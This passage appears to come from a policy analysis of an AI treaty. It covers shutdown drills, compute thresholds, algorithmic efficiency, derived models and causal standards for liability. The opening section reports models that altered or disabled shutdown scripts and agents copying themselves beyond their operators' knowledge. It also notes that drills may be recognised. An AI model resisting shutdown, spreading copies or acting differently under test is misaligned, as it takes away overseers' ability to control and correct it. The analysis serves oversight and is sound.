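This duty is easier to verify than a definition of loss of control. An inspector can give the order, start a clock and check the logs and power use. The operator breaches the duty by missing or failing a drill, which can happen long before an accident. Drills would also reveal some passive losses of control. If a hospital keeps postponing its drill because it can't treat patients without the system, its managers no longer have a practical way to turn it off, regardless of the contract's terms. They would need a manual fallback before they could comply.

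Like any other test, a drill can give misleading results because the system may recognise it. TC260's framework also cites reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Inspectors should therefore hold some drills without warning and test means of shutdown that don't depend on the model, such as cutting its power or network connection.

A drill also reaches only the copies the operator knows about. Bollinger and colleagues judge that unexpected copies are difficult to detect from public information but much more feasible to detect with a regulator's access. They think the best place to look is traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models, because an agent using one of those models has to contact the company running it at every step. An agent running entirely on its own hardware leaves far fewer traces. A treaty would have to give its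 inspectors this access, because the duty to keep an off switch would not have led them to D.

The hardest case is a model whose weights anyone can download. Its developer can't stop copies on other people's computers, and TC260's framework lists the inability to update or repair every copy as a weakness of open models. A rule that made developers responsible for stopping every copy would in effect ban the release of covered models. China would probably object, since its companies have promoted open models partly as a tool for cyber defence. The treaty could instead make whoever runs a copy responsible for stopping it. Most businesses could comply with that, but inspectors would first have to find out who was running copies.

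## Whether training computation still tracks danger

A clause about escaped agents can work without a compute threshold, but most treaty drafts still use one to decide which training runs are legal and which models inspectors see. Such a threshold makes sense only if training with more computation continues to produce more dangerous models for as long as the treaty lasts.

It is fairly safe to assume that more training computation produces more capable models when the training methods are the same. The disagreement is mostly about future methods. If they produce the same ability with a tenth of the computation, a threshold that drafters chose carefully in 2026 may cover the wrong models by 2028.

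### Strong models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had been the main cause of recent growth in what AI models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) also reports a forecast from Kaplan's article that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning, so the total isn't below 10^26 merely because later stages of training were left out.

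California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators wanted to cover the strongest models, but the laws evidently miss some. Anthropic can release a model trained with less computation, however capable, without publishing the information that SB 53 requires for a frontier model.

Anthropic's statement was only about "most" of its models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that this is consistent with its largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it has trained a single model above that threshold. The disclosure therefore shows that the law misses particular models, but it doesn't show that Anthropic itself falls outside the law. If Kaplan's forecast comes true, a company could be at the frontier without being covered by the law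 at all.

This problem is less serious for the stricter treaty drafts for now, though the trend should concern their drafters. A model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP would fall outside California's definition but would use 50 times the computation allowed by the MIRI draft.

### Sixfold a year, very roughly

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure that trend. They combined 1,324 test results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability score for each model. Then they assumed a simple relationship:

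C = k × ln(F) + b.

C is the capability score and F is the training computation in FLOP. The number k says how much extra computation helps, and b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models that a developer had trained by the same recipe at different sizes, and they had enough data for only three such families, all generations of Meta's Llama. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of

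exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate rests on only three model families, and their results differ. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. When they looked at the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate was ninefold.

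Other estimates vary widely too. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the computation needed to match a famous image-recognition program fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research on language models in which efficiency doubles every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. At the high end, the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* looks at how much less computation later developers need to match an existing model. A commenter objected that some of the existing models, such as Grok 3, had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later developer would look efficient by comparison.

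The sixfold figure may also be out of date. Cotra and Denain measured a recent sharp drop in OpenAI's pre-training loss, which may be a sign of faster progress, though loss also falls when a developer uses more computation. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks progress may keep speeding up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger. Anthropic has not published how much each new method contributed, so outsiders can't check.

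### What happens to a fixed limit

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP and nobody changes the number for three years. At sixfold a year, methods improve by a factor of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. A developer who stays just inside the limit can then build what would have taken about 2×10^26 FLOP when the treaty began, which is twice California's threshold. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

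| Gain per year | What 10^24 FLOP achieves after three years, in FLOP at the starting methods | Limit needed after three years to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2.5-fold (doubling every nine months) | 1.6×10^25 | 6×10^22 |
| sixfold | 2.2×10^26 | 5×10^21 |
| twentyfold | 8×10^27 | 1.3×10^20 |

Three years is a short time for a treaty. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests didn't loosen like this, because an explosion of that size was as destructive in 1990 as in 1974.

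The Parties could try to keep up by dividing the limit by six every year. After about two and a half years, the ban would start below 10^22 operations, the level at which the MIRI draft now begins monitoring. After five years, it would start at 1.3×10^20, which a single H100 running at full speed could perform in a day and a half and a good gaming PC in a couple of weeks. By then the treaty would be regulating ordinary computing, and the argument that thousands of chips are hard to hide would no longer apply.

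This calculation probably overstates the problem for small runs, because it assumes that methods improve equally fast at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that progress has benefited developers of large models more than developers of small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which a new design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If most improvements are like that, a developer kept below 10^24 FLOP gets only part of the benefit, and the limit lasts longer than the table suggests. Ho and colleagues did not have the data to test this.

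### Computation spent on answers

Training is only part of what makes a system capable. Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, for example by writing out long chains of reasoning or trying many solutions and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds that all of them count training computation and none attaches a duty to inference, which means running a finished model.

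A model below the threshold might therefore perform like one above it if someone uses enough computation to run it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make training-computation thresholds unworkable. As of March 2025, the main limit was that many techniques for using more computation stopped improving performance after a point. But the paper shows a case in which performance was still rising after a 10,000-fold increase in computation.

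The MIRI draft reduces the danger only slightly. The 16 H100 chips it leaves unmonitored could generate about a billion tokens a day from a 70-billion-parameter model, even at a tenth of full speed. That is as much text as several thousand novels, or enough for a great many attempts at one problem.

The obvious fix would be to count inference computation as well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of training and inference computation, each multiplied by a weight. The choice of weights greatly affects how models compare. With equal weights, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count the same as one trained with 10^26 FLOP if it used 100 times as much inference computation. If inference had half the weight of training, the first model would have to use 10,000 times as much.

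*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) explains why an inspector would struggle to apply any such formula. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference than with training, and the relationship varies with the task. Several people can share the work. An agent can store its results for another agent to pick up next week, so it isn't clear where one run ends, and an agent that keeps learning while it works is training and running at once. Adding up all of a model's computation wouldn't help, because the total mostly measures how many customers the model has, and a popular homework assistant would exceed the limit long before a private model used to design one pathogen.

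A simpler proposal in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* is to keep a threshold of 10^26 but add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to use extra inference. An inspector could check whether a model had received such training. But the leading language models now routinely receive it, so only the lower threshold would matter for them.

### Small models with one dangerous skill

A compute threshold would miss case B, the biology model trained with 10^23 FLOP, even on the day the treaty was signed, so improving algorithms aren't the reason. The usual argument for thresholds concerns general-purpose models, which need a great deal of computation because they learn a bit of everything. A model that learns only about proteins can be very good in that field with much less computation.

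AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a share of a Nobel Prize, took roughly 3×10^21 FLOP to train. It is among the most useful scientific models ever built, yet it falls below even the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. AlphaFold 2 is not regarded as a weapon, but a harmful model trained with a similar amount of computation would also fall below that threshold.

Drafters can set a separate, lower threshold for biological models, as Biden's executive order did. This would cover some biological models that fall below the general threshold, without adding rules for chatbots or translation programs. It would still miss models as small as AlphaFold 2, as well as small models in other fields that the drafters hadn't considered.

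### The biggest runs still come first

Supporters of thresholds can fairly reply to Kaplan's figures that new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models. Kaplan agrees that computation is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues found that better methods would add about 0.3 points a year to their capability score if computation stayed constant, while the frontier rose by 0.55 points a year. On those figures, nearly half the progress up to 2025 came from sources other than better methods, chiefly bigger training runs.

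Nesov makes the argument with a guess about Fable 5.0. If training it took 3×10^26 FLOP, and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match its successors. A compute threshold could then cover the first model with a dangerous ability, even if it missed later models that reached the same ability with less compute.

If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that first takes 3×10^26 FLOP comes within reach of a 10^24 run after a little over three years. About a year after that, someone could reproduce it in three months on 16 unmonitored H100s. A treaty that registers and tests large models would therefore get useful warning from a narrow rule that covers only a few giant runs. A treaty that bans runs above 10^24 would lose that warning, because nobody would train the giant model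 that would have revealed the danger, and the first sign of it may come from a legal run.

backslashN worries about the unmonitored chips in particular. A proposal called Plan A would let researchers publish their algorithms, on the theory that governments would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier models take less computation than people thought, smaller clusters are big enough, and secret projects are easier to run.

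### Filters and lower limits

Another reply is that the threshold only needs to be a filter that selects models for closer review, as Heim and Koessler propose. If it flags A, the large harmless model, testers will examine A and clear it.

A computation threshold used to select models for review must not miss dangerous ones, because nobody examines the models below it. Drafters can reduce the number missed by lowering the threshold, but this would also subject hundreds of models to unnecessary review. A review burdens each developer much less than a ban. Still, the reviews would be capability tests, which rival states find hard to trust.

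Lowering the limit over time has the same drawback. Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25, according to 凤凰网. That would offset about 15 months of progress at sixfold a year. In October the investor David Sacks objected to a bill that used the lower threshold and that he said Anthropic had written. He said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

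That is an exaggeration today, but the direction is right. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its full speed, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. SB 53 softens the effect by applying its heavier duties only to companies with large revenues. A treaty on catastrophic risk can't easily do that, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when its owner has little revenue.

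### Restricting the research

In the MIRI draft agreement, Scher and colleagues accept that AI would keep improving under a fixed limit on training computation, and that models trained at 10^24 FLOP may be much more capable by the time the agreement takes effect. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

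The logic is sound, because if research restrictions cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, the limit would loosen by a factor of about 3.4 in three years instead of 216. The restrictions would also reduce the software overhang, the unused improvements that build up behind a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that these improvements can leak or be stolen. They were writing about a limit on loss, which they would support even without research restrictions because of the delay it would bring, but would much prefer with them.

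Restricting research, though, would broaden the treaty more than any of the other replies, extending it from the few hundred buildings covered by a compute threshold to what people write on whiteboards. A method that makes it cheaper to train a dangerous model usually makes it cheaper to train a hospital's model too, so officials can't sort papers by purpose. Small experiments may also need only a few chips, an amount the rest of the treaty deliberately leaves unregulated.

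Governments have tried to restrict ideas before. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to classified files. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Bomb design is a tiny field with almost no civilian use, whereas machine learning has hundreds of thousands of researchers, and most of them want their work to make training cheaper.

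A looser rule might be enough, such as forbidding large companies to run experiments on training efficiency. Academics would still make some progress, so the limit on training computation would have to fall occasionally, but not sixfold a year.

### What testers could measure each year

The two sides could settle much of this with one series of measurements. Every year, testers would give the best models trained with no more than 10^24 FLOP the same tests of dangerous skills, with the same effort to bring those skills out. They would compare the results with what the largest models could do in earlier years.

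Developers already have most of the data. Kaplan published scores for Anthropic's models but not the exact computation used to train each one. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit could perhaps check those figures. If the computation needed for a given capability does fall sixfold a year, and this holds at that scale, the best small models of 2029 should match models that took about 2×10^26 FLOP in 2026. If they are still well behind, a fixed limit can protect people for most of a decade, but if they catch up within a year, any limit the Parties set will be outdated too soon to be worth negotiating.

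## Whether thresholds can cover fine-tuned, distilled and merged models

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that anyone who wants a strong model has to use a lot of compute to train it. A developer who starts from an existing model can skip most of that training. In 2025 Alibaba said that people had made more than 100,000 models from its open Qwen family. Presumably almost all of them are harmless, so a treaty that covered every one would be far too broad. But if it ignored derived models, it would miss any that got a dangerous ability from a regulated model.

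C, the distilled model, is one test of how the rules handle this. Two more invented cases help:

- Case E is a small fine-tune of an open model that took 5×10^24 FLOP to train.
- Case F is a merge of two open models, each trained with 6×10^24 FLOP. Making it involved no training.

The source models in E and F are realistic. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5×10^24 FLOP.

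### What each kind costs to make

Fine-tuning uses the same kind of computation as the original training, so the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token applies. If E's source has 100 billion parameters and the developer trains it on 100 million tokens of medical text, the fine-tuning takes 6×10^19 FLOP. That is about 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training, and a server with eight H100s could do it in an afternoon.

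Distillation takes more compute, because the developer is training another model, often from scratch. C's 5×10^23 FLOP would be enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Someone also has to run A to generate training text for C. If A has a trillion parameters and generates a trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that takes 2×10^24 FLOP, four times as much as training C. C's total could therefore plausibly be 5×10^23 FLOP if it includes only C's own training, 2.5×10^24 if it also includes running A to generate the text, or about 2×10^26 if it includes A's training as well.

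Merging models takes very little compute. The simplest method averages each parameter in one model with the matching parameter in the other. For two models with 70 billion parameters each, that is about 2×10^11 operations, which a laptop with enough memory could do in seconds. The models need matching designs, and most merges combine fine-tunes of the same original model.

### California and New York

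Under California's SB 53, a model's total compute includes the original training run plus any further training or other "material modifications" that a developer makes to an existing model. If someone fine-tunes a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, the result is a frontier model however small the fine-tune, because the original operations count toward the total.

It is less clear that anyone would have duties as a result. SB 53 puts its duties on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has used enough computation to meet the threshold. An outsider who uses 10^20 FLOP to fine-tune A hasn't done that, at least on the most natural reading. But the point doesn't seem settled, because the law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether New York's law, which now has the same wording, applies to them.

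Distillation fits the wording badly, because training C leaves A unmodified. C's total under SB 53 is probably 5×10^23 operations, far below the threshold. E and F are also below it, even if all the compute behind them is counted.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, explicitly defined "frontier model" to include any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

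That clause would have missed C. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of full speed, training C costs about $700,000. The act counted only the final training run, so the cost of generating text with A wouldn't have counted toward the $5 million. Even above $5 million, the act's duties fell only on "large developers", which had spent over $100 million training frontier models. A start-up that distilled a model for $6 million would have had a frontier model but no duties under the act. The clause mostly stopped companies that the act already covered from leaving out their smaller models.

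The amendments of March 2026 removed the distillation clause when they repealed the whole article. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's cumulative wording. Governor Hochul had complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but her complaint was about the bill in general and doesn't show that distillation was the problem.

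### The one-third rule

The EU's approach depends on who makes the derived model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anything a company does to its own model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mention distillation and merging in this context. If a developer derives a new model from its own model with systemic risk, the new model would seem to share that classification.

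A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. That threshold is 6.7×10^25 FLOP for a model the size of A and 1.7×10^24 FLOP for E's source model, which is about 28,000 times what E used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

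The guidelines make the threshold relative because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. This is a fair way to decide who must complete the documentation, but a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a little fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A rule that covers only modifications using at least a third of the original model's training computation would not apply to such fine-tuning.

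The European Commission sensibly gives a fallback threshold to modifiers who don't know and can't estimate how much computation the source model took. It is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the source has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. For a source like A, this threshold is 20 times lower than the one that would apply if the computation were known. A treaty could likewise apply its stricter limit to models of unknown ancestry, so that nobody gains by not finding out where a model came from.

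C may not count as a modification, though, if another company trained it from scratch on A's output. It would then be a new general-purpose model, because it generates text and used more than 10^23 FLOP. The EU would presume that it has systemic risk if its cumulative total exceeded 10^25 FLOP. In a distillation, the guidelines exclude the computation used to train the parent model from that total, but include the computation used to generate non-public training text, even text the developer discarded. On the figures above, C's total is 2.5×10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold. If A had generated all 10 trillion tokens, the total would be over 2×10^25 FLOP, and the presumption would apply.

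For a merged model, the guidelines add up the training computation of the models that went into it, so F's total is 1.2×10^25 FLOP. F is therefore over the threshold, although neither parent is and the merge took only a few seconds of arithmetic. But if both parents are light fine-tunes of one model that took nearly 6×10^24 FLOP to train, counting that model's computation only once would keep F below the threshold. The guidelines don't specify whether to count it once or twice. Counting it twice would make little sense, since anyone could then double a model's total by merging it with a near copy.

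It is also unclear whether the person who made F is a provider. The merge used no training computation of its own, which puts it below the one-third threshold. But if the second parent's training counts as part of the modification, the figure is 100%. Someone covered because of the higher total could at least argue that F isn't among the most advanced models, though they would have to supply the evidence.

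### Is a merge a training run?

The limits in the MIRI draft take almost no account of a model's ancestry. They apply to each training run, and the limit is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for "post-training", which includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement. That is 2% of the computation originally used to train E's source model, which makes the limit much stricter than the EU's threshold of one third. E's own training used too little computation to require reporting.

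Training C with 5×10^23 FLOP is legal with the inspectors' approval if the developer starts from random parameters, because the run counts as pre-training. If the developer starts from an existing small model, the same run counts as post-training and uses five times the compute allowed. Developers often start from an existing model because it saves effort. The small model already has some ability, which is a reason to treat this route more strictly, but A probably contributes most of C's important abilities in both cases.

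Scher and colleagues explain in the commentary that the lower limit is meant for models that predate the agreement, but the draft text applies it to all post-training. A new model that took 5×10^23 FLOP to pre-train and 2×10^23 to fine-tune would break the lower limit, even though the total is below the main limit of 10^24. The draft also doesn't specify whether compute from several rounds of post-training on one model is added together, which a final text would have to settle.

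For F, the question is whether merging counts as a training run. Under the draft, a training run has to optimise parameters, using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Averaging two sets of parameters changes them but doesn't optimise them, because it has no objective and doesn't include a check on whether the result is better. A plain merge is therefore probably not a training run. If the developer tries a thousand blends and keeps the one that scores best on a test, that is a search, and probably does count as a training run.

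Adding "merging" to the definition would make almost no practical difference. Testing a thousand blends of a 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens each takes about 1.4×10^20 FLOP, far below the level at which monitoring starts, so F would still fall outside the treaty. The drafters would also have to count the compute used to train the parent models, as the EU does.

| Rule | C (distilled) | E (small fine-tune) | F (merge) |
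|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | not a frontier model | not a frontier model | not a frontier model |
| RAISE as first passed | below the $5 million floor | not a frontier model | not a frontier model |
| EU guidelines | depends on who made it and how much text A wrote | no new provider | possibly systemic risk |
| MIRI draft | needs approval if trained from scratch, otherwise banned | unrestricted | unrestricted |

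### When the source is in another country

If inspectors have the parameters of two models, they can check fairly well whether one was derived from the other by fine-tuning or merging. Fine-tuning usually changes the parameters only slightly, so the similarity is easy to measure. A distilled model need not share any parameters with its source, because it learns from text the source produced. Its developer may have obtained that text through an ordinary paid account.

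In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US congressional committee. These are claims by competitors, based on logs that outsiders can't see. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges, roughly 1%, to DeepSeek, and a company might make that many just to compare Claude with its own model.

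Taken at face value, though, the figures show how little computation is involved. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total is 32 billion. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on all of them would take

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^9) ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

This is just above the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold and about an eighth of its limit on post-training. At 1,000 tokens per exchange it would be below both, and no inspector would see the data. The student models would still be large, since Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at about 3×10^24 FLOP. Training on the distilled text would add little to that total, and a count of operations can't show how much the text contributed.

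Suppose a treaty made C's status depend on whether it was descended from A, and that A was developed in California and C in Hangzhou. The American company would have records of what its customers asked, the Chinese company would have the training data, and neither would want to hand these over. China could reasonably suspect that the Americans were using the treaty to hold back a competitor, and the United States could suspect that a denial of descent was false. Even an honest developer in Hangzhou couldn't calculate C's total by the EU method, because the number of operations A needs to write a token depends on A's design, which its developer may keep secret.

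The MIRI draft could help inspectors detect distillation, because it lets them see the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. A company that believed somebody had distilled its model could give the inspectors digital fingerprints of the model's outputs, and they could look for matches without taking any data away. Many matches would be good evidence of distillation. Finding none would prove little, as would matches with text that is freely available online. The European Commission leaves public synthetic text out of its count because it may be impossible to tell from other public text.

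The treaty should treat a distilled model the same whether or not the source model's developer consented to the distillation. Anthropic's complaint is partly about broken terms of service, which is a commercial matter. A distilled model that can help someone make a nerve agent is just as dangerous if its developer had a licence to distil the source model.

### Four ways to close the gap

**Inherited status** means that a derived model keeps its source's classification. It is the only one of these rules that would cover both C and a tiny fine-tune of A without further calculation. It is also by far the broadest. If one covered model had as many descendants as Qwen, the treaty would cover 100,000 models, most of them made for tasks such as writing marketing copy or answering tax questions. The classification would also pass indefinitely from C to its descendants and from them to theirs. So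 much chatbot output is now on the web that almost any new language model has probably learned something from an older one, and could inherit its classification.

The burden on developers of derived models depends on which rules carry over from the source model. Most of them would find a ban intolerable, but adding a model to a register might take five minutes. The EU limits a modifier's paperwork to the modification itself, and a treaty could do the same. It could also let developers show that a derived model lacks the abilities that put its source on the list, though somebody would have to judge the evidence.

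**Cumulative counting** is less precise than it looks. When the source is far above the threshold, adding its computation has the same effect as inherited status, because C's own training adds only 0.25% to A's total. Cumulative counting also treats a model that learned from a thousand of A's answers the same as one that learned from a trillion tokens. Counting the computation used to generate the training text, as the EU does, is fairer because the total rises with the amount of text the student model learned from. Both versions need figures from the source's developer, so they work best within one company or for open models with published figures.

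**Capability tests** can be applied to a derived model without knowing what it was derived from. B, the small biology model, would get the same test as a fine-tune of A with the same skill. But testers can't examine 100,000 models thoroughly, and a developer in another country may not let them examine any. Testing the source model for what others could turn it into would take less work. The RAISE Act as first passed had a similar requirement. Large developers had to describe in their safety protocols how they would test whether a model could "be modified" or "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The amended act's list of what developers must publish doesn't include this, which may be a bigger loss than the distillation clause.

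**Controls on release** apply to the original model before anyone derives others from it. A treaty could require a review before anyone publishes the parameters of a model trained with more than, say, 10^25 FLOP. This would be the easiest of the four options to verify, because few companies train such models and other governments can easily see when one appears online. It would also be the hardest for China to accept, because its companies rely heavily on open models. For models offered only as a paid service, the equivalent would be to require companies to check the identity of bulk customers and record their usage. If Anthropic is right about the 24,000 accounts, these checks would have to be much better than past ones.

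The most practical approach is probably to require a review before release and a short registration for derived models that someone publishes or sells, and to allow testing of any that look worrying. The developer of a derived model would have to name the model it came from, and inspectors would need evidence only if they doubted the answer.

None of this can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The MIRI draft covers such models only through its limit on further training, and someone could repeat E's fine-tune more than 1,600 times before using as much computation as the limit allows.

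## How much an AI system must contribute to a catastrophe

A treaty on AI catastrophe needs a causal standard, which is a rule on how much an AI system has to contribute to the harm. In many of the disasters the treaty is meant to prevent, a person does most of what is needed and a model only helps. If any help from AI were enough, the treaty would cover a bombing because the bombers had asked a chatbot to translate a train timetable. If the model had to do nearly everything, the treaty would miss most terrorist attacks.

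### "Materially contribute" and its rivals

California's SB 53 covers a risk only if a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm. The law doesn't define "materially". The House of Lords set a low threshold for similar words in 1956, when it held that dust from some of a factory's machines had materially contributed to a worker's lung disease because their share was more than negligible, although more of the dust came from another source.

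The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024, AGORA's copy) covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model. "Enabled" suggests that the attackers couldn't have caused the harm without the model, but "materially" is open to dispute. The bill was more specific about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, covering only those that a model carried out or gave "precise instructions" for, which an investigator with the logs could check.

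The RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate first passed it, used the same phrase but added three conditions for harm inflicted by a human attacker. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, the attacker's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the harm had to be something that better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced. The second condition is very demanding. Hardly any of a chatbot's users are terrorists, so an attack is almost never a probable consequence of releasing the chatbot. The final act uses California's wording instead, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

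Courts often start with a simpler test, called but-for causation, under which the model counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. On its own, this test is too broad, because the hired van would count too. It is also too narrow when causes overlap. If an attacker consulted two models and either would have been enough, each developer can say that the attack would have happened anyway. Minnesota's supreme court considered a similar problem in a 1920 case, in which a fire started by a railway had merged with another fire and burned a man's property. It held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial factor in the damage.

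### What one state owes another

International law separates the question of whether a state broke a rule from what it has to pay. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) did this in an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. As the law firm HSF Kramer summarises it, a state can be responsible, without proof of causation, for failing to limit emissions by private companies. But another state that wants reparation has to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage.

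The International Court of Justice left open the possibility of successful claims. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that a state can be responsible for damage even if other causes contributed to it. The American Society of International Law reports that the court thought the causal link more tenuous than for local pollution, but not impossible to prove.

The opinion draws on an older duty to prevent significant harm across borders. An arbitral tribunal applied a version of this duty to Canada in 1941, over a smelter whose fumes had damaged farmland in Washington State. According to A&O Shearman, the duty requires a stringent standard of care for the climate and binds even states that are not party to the climate treaties.

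An AI treaty could separate breach from payment in the same way. Suppose terrorists abroad used a company's model, and the company's government had never required the treaty's tests. The other Parties could establish a breach by showing that nobody ran the tests, without proving that the model made any difference.

Compensation would be much harder to win. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but ordered no compensation because it couldn't conclude that action by Serbia would have averted the genocide. By that standard, a state that let a company skip its tests would pay nothing unless the victims could show that testing would have stopped the attack. *Causation in the Law of State Responsibility*, an article in the British Yearbook of International Law, argues that reparation should depend on whether the injury was foreseeable, not on whether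 the link was direct. That test would suit AI better. The attacker's decision always comes between a model's release and the harm, which makes the link indirect, but experts have been predicting such attacks for years.

### Marginal uplift in numbers

Marginal uplift is how much an AI system adds to what a person could have done without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term, partly because it is unclear from the label which quantity the study measures. The choice of quantity can matter a great deal.

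Suppose 1,000 groups attempt the same attack. Without the model, 10 groups (1%) succeed, compared with 30 (3%) when they use it.

- The chance of success rises by 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points.
- The risk triples, because 3 / 1 = 3.
- The share of successes attributable to the model is (3 − 1) / 3, or two thirds.

Twenty of the 30 successful attacks wouldn't have succeeded without the model. Nobody can tell which 20, but any one of the 30 more likely than not needed the model to succeed, and "more likely than not" is the usual standard of proof in a civil court.

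Now suppose the model raises an attack's chance of success only from 1% to 1.5%. Out of 1,000 attacks, 15 succeed instead of 10, so the share attributable to the model is (1.5 − 1) / 1.5, or one third. A more-likely-than-not test fails for all 15 attacks, although five of them wouldn't have succeeded without the model. The model meets this test only if it more than doubles the risk. American courts have applied the same arithmetic to medicines. In 1995 a federal appeals court required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk.

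The table applies each standard to one successful attack. The answers below the first row are judgements, because none of the texts gives a number.

| Standard | Model raises 1% to 3% | Model raises 1% to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| But-for, more likely than not | met | not met |
| "Materially contribute" (SB 53) | probably met | met if anything above negligible counts |
| "Caused or materially enabled" (SB 1047) | probably met | doubtful |
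| RAISE Act as first passed | doubtful, since the attack has to be a probable consequence | doubtful, for the same reason |
| "Sufficiently direct and certain" (ICJ) | doubtful | very doubtful |

Doubling is a poor threshold for a treaty on catastrophe, because five extra attacks could kill many people even if they fall short of doubling the total. It also gives odd results when attackers differ in skill. If a model raises a hobbyist's chance of success from 0.001% to 0.01%, nine tenths of the successes are attributable to it and the test is met, though the hobbyist will almost certainly still fail. If it raises a well-funded laboratory's chance from 40% to 60%, only a third are attributable, so the test isn't met. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly argues that states may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that a modest improvement could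 matter more in absolute terms. It recommends measuring uplift separately for different kinds of user.

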